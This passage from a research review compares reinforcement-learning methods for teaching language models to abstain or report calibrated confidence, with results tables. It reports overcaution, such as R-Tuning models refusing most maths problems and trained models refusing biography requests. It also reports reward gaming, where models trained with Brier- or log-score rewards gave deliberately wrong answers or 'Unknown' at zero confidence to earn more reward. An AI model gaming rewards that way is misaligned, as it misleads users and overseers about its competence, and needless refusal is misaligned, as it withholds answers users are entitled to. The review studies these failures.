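| Abstention scored as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
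| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The third and fifth rows differ only in the reward for abstaining, and that difference cut Llama's wrong answers from 63.3% to 20.5%. When the TruthRL models answered, they were right about 60% of the time, compared with 38% for Llama and 27% for Qwen before training. This is consistent with models answering only when their chance of being right is above 50%.

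The RLHF row gives mixed evidence about preference training itself. Without documents, RLHF slightly increased the share of wrong answers in both models. With retrieved documents, it reduced the share from 54.1% to 49.6% for Llama and from 46.5% to 45.6% for Qwen. Both models had already been through post-training, so these results measure the effect of additional RLHF.

### Too many abstentions and lost answers

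R-Tuning can make a model abstain too often. Wei and colleagues trained Llama models on CRAG, then tested them on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The original model got 83.0% of the problems right. The R-Tuning version abstained on 91.3% and got 2.4% right, while the TruthRL version abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

The comparison is a little unfair to R-Tuning. Ordinary SFT on the same questions also cut accuracy on GSM8K, to 16.3%, so imitating short answers damaged the model's mathematics even without abstention. Wei and colleagues' version was also harsher than the original, because it replaced the answer with "I don't know" whenever all 256 attempts failed. Still, reinforcement learning has an advantage. It scores the model's current answers, so when the model starts getting a type of question right, answering is rewarded more than abstaining.

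A model that abstains when unsure will inevitably lose some right answers. If it is 30% sure of each of 100 answers, about 30 will be right, and any confidence threshold above 30% gives up all of those to avoid about 70 errors. In the table, Llama's accuracy after TruthRL was only 1.1 points lower than the original model's, but 5.7 points lower than that of the version that always guessed. For Qwen, the differences were 4.1 and 10.0 points.

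How many right answers a developer should give up depends on how bad a wrong one is. Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, which moves the threshold. With $r$ for that reward, answering pays when $2p - 1 > r$. These are the results for Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
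| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The second row has 7.5 points fewer errors than the first and 1.1 points fewer right answers, a trade almost anyone would accept. The third row has 3.6 points fewer errors than the second, but 6.1 points fewer right answers. Wei and colleagues call this excessive abstention, which is fair if an error does only as much harm as a right answer does good. But the third row is the best of the three for a lawyer who would give up three real citations to avoid one invented case.

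Wang and colleagues trained models with a much lower confidence threshold for short answers. A right answer scored 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so answering had a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the model was more than 10% confident. On SimpleQA, Qwen3 4B's wrong answers fell from 70.6% of questions to 13.0%, while its right answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. Only 12% of the answers it still gave were right, which is close to the 10% threshold but far too low for a user who trusts the answers without checking them.

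### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

RLCR leaves the threshold to whoever uses the model. Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two different paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with evidence missing. They compared RLCR with a correctness-only reward:

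| Damani and colleagues | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUC | Accuracy, six other tests | ECE | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The correctness-only model was right 63% of the time on HotpotQA and had an ECE of 0.37. That matches its 37% rate of wrong answers, which suggests that it claimed to be certain of practically every answer. Its AUC was 0.50, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR fixed most of this with almost no loss of accuracy. Its calibration got worse on unfamiliar tests but was still much better than the base model's.

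*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic score instead. With confidence $c$, a right answer earns $\log c$ and a wrong one earns $\log(1-c)$. Near-certainty about a wrong answer therefore brings a very large penalty, which the researchers cap. They trained Llama 3 8B on trivia questions and report substantially better calibration, including on tests the model hadn't trained on. They also tried Leng and colleagues' PPO-M and PPO-C, which don't require information about which answers are correct. ECE was 0.33 with PPO-M and 0.36 with PPO-C, compared with 0.35 for the untrained model.

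The logarithmic reward gives no credit for a correct answer in itself. If it were used to train the answer as well as the confidence, it would reward a model for giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero, since that earns the maximum score. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid this by generating the answer first and training only the confidence that follows.

The danger is real when a model learns to answer and to state its confidence at the same time. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained Qwen2.5 3B with a range of rewards and measured its accuracy:

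| Tan and colleagues | HotpotQA with missing paragraphs: easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath: easy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correctness-only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness and Brier score (as in RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

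The third row follows from the algebra. With twice the Brier score, an honest answer earns $p(2p-1)$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving one whenever it is less than 50% sure. For the log score, the cutoff is about 65%. Some models collected this higher reward by replying "Unknown" with zero confidence, which looks like caution.

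The theory doesn't predict when a model will learn this. On BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, doubling the Brier score hardly changed accuracy, even on problems the model got right only a third of the time.

Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence. Models trained with them tended to become less overconfident, as intended. These rewards should never favor wrong answers, but training with the most cautious one still cut accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%.

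### Letting the user choose the threshold

TruthRL fixes the confidence threshold for answering during training, but no single threshold suits everyone. Someone brainstorming names for a pub quiz may want a guess at 30% confidence, while someone asking about a drug dose may want 99%. With RLCR, an application can hide answers below whatever confidence the user chooses. Kalai and colleagues proposed a more direct method, stating the threshold and the penalty in the prompt and letting the model decide whether to answer.

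Wu and colleagues tried to train this behaviour into Qwen3 4B. They picked a random threshold for each mathematics problem, told the model what it was, and applied the matching penalty with GRPO. But the model refused about as often whatever the threshold, and it refused too much even at a threshold of zero, where guessing carries no penalty. They attributed this to noise from mixing so many thresholds and turned to stated confidence instead.

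He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a more specific cause in the way GRPO standardises rewards. Suppose four of eight answers are right and four are wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, the rewards are 1 and −1, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 0.9, they are 1 and −9, with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 5. Both pairs standardise to +1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect. The same happens in any group that contains only two of the three outcomes (right, wrong and abstaining), and groups with all three were rare.

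Their method, RLEC, makes three changes:

1. It stops dividing by the standard deviation, so a larger penalty has a larger effect.
2. It multiplies all the rewards for a threshold $t$ by $(1-t)^b$. This keeps high thresholds from dominating the training, and it doesn't change when answering pays, because every reward shrinks by the same factor.
3. It raises $b$ from 0 to 1 during training. With $b$ at 0 throughout, abstention rates fluctuated sharply, and with $b$ at 1 throughout, the model ignored the threshold again.

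He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions. When they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate across eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Changing the threshold had little effect on their own versions of TruthRL and of Wu and colleagues' method. RLEC also stopped responding to the threshold when they put the standard deviation back, which is good evidence for their diagnosis.

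But a model can respond to a threshold without meeting it, and 81% is short of the 90% requested. The gap varies greatly between subjects. The table covers RLEC's larger model, with 30 billion parameters. The shortfall is how far accuracy fell below the threshold on average, and the score gives $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining:

| He and colleagues | Accuracy when it must answer | Average shortfall | Score |
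|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 76.7% | 0.2 points | +0.336 |
| HotpotQA | 66.6% | 0.9 points | +0.258 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 27.3% | 0.0 points | +0.091 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 20.0% | 20.9 points | −0.015 |
| SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | 8.3% | 36.8 points | −0.132 |

On the last two tests, a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. The shortfall on SimpleQA Verified implies that when the model could abstain, the answers it gave were right only about 9% of the time, barely more often than when it had to answer every question. Difficulty alone can't explain this, because the model also fails most AIME problems but tends to skip the ones it would get wrong.

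This is bad news for preventing invented details, since recalling a docket number is much more like answering a SimpleQA question than solving a competition problem. He and colleagues suggest that confidence is less useful when the model lacks the fact. But a model should abstain when it lacks a fact, and the mix of training questions may be the problem. Half of them were mathematics problems. If the HotpotQA half was split as in Damani and colleagues' version, only about one in six of all the training questions lacked both relevant paragraphs and so depended on recall alone. Wang and colleagues trained on trivia questions, and their 4-billion-parameter model learned to leave most SimpleQA questions unanswered. An obvious next experiment is to add trivia questions to RLEC's training data.

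### Long answers

A short answer is either right or wrong, but a biography may call for fifteen facts that the model can state correctly and five that it can't. If the model refuses to write the biography, it leaves out the fifteen as well. After Wang and colleagues' training, Qwen3 4B refused about 30% of requests for biographies, and MiMo 7B refused about 20%.

Wang and colleagues interpret the refusals as caution that the models learned from short questions and carried over to long ones. Their all-or-nothing reward for long answers could also have caused the refusals, because a refusal makes no claims that could be false. They counted such refusals as correct in their evaluation. If the training reward did the same, the models had a direct incentive to refuse, and the result is weak evidence that caution carried over from short questions.

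Wu and colleagues tried a finer-grained approach, in which the model writes a complete answer and the interface highlights the claims the model is unsure of. They had no labels for individual steps, so they trained the model's confidence in each step using only whether the final answer was right. They measured the benefit by comparing the ratio of right to wrong output before and after removing output below a confidence threshold, averaged over all thresholds. On hard mathematics problems, the log of this ratio rose by 0.806 when the model could withhold whole answers, but by only 0.183 when it flagged individual claims. Assuming natural logarithms, the ratio improved by a factor of 2.2 with whole answers and 1.2 with individual claims.

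Even that modest result may not carry over to biographies. A wrong step in a proof usually makes the final answer wrong, so checking the answer also gives some evidence about each step. A wrong middle name doesn't make the rest of a biography wrong, so a developer would probably need to check the claims one by one, as FActScore does.

### Whether users would put up with it

Many people worry that users will abandon a chatbot that often says it doesn't know. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked refusals down more than any other fault, but they were rating single answers to requests that a model could reasonably fulfil. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people who got feedback learned to use a model's hedges almost perfectly, which suggests that people can come to value honest hedging. Neither study lasted long enough to show whether people stopped using the product. A developer could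 find out by randomly assigning users to different thresholds for abstaining and counting how many return after a few months. A test lasting only days could mislead, because users need time to discover which confident answers were false.

Users also lose fewer right answers than the abstention rate suggests. TruthRL made Llama abstain on an additional 33.7% of questions, and 32.6 points of that replaced wrong answers. Search reduces the loss further. When Wei and colleagues supplied retrieved documents, TruthRL's abstention rate fell from 48.5% to 36.8%, and its share of right answers rose from 31.0% to 44.4%.

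Commercial models already differ greatly in how often they abstain, as Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when Topaz and colleagues asked them for references. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 even though it declined about half of those requests. But few customers ask for references from memory, so that rate may not reflect how often the model abstains in everyday use.

Large commercial models also aren't automatically better at judging their own answers. On the hard mathematics problems, where Wu and colleagues' small model gained 0.806 from withholding answers, GPT-5 gained 0.207. Wu and colleagues had trained the small model on mathematics for this purpose, so the comparison favored it. On SimpleQA, which it hadn't trained for, its calibration error was about the same as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it got far fewer answers right. A model that is usually wrong can get a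 low calibration error by reporting low confidence on every answer, so the SimpleQA result doesn't show that the small model can identify the few answers it has right.
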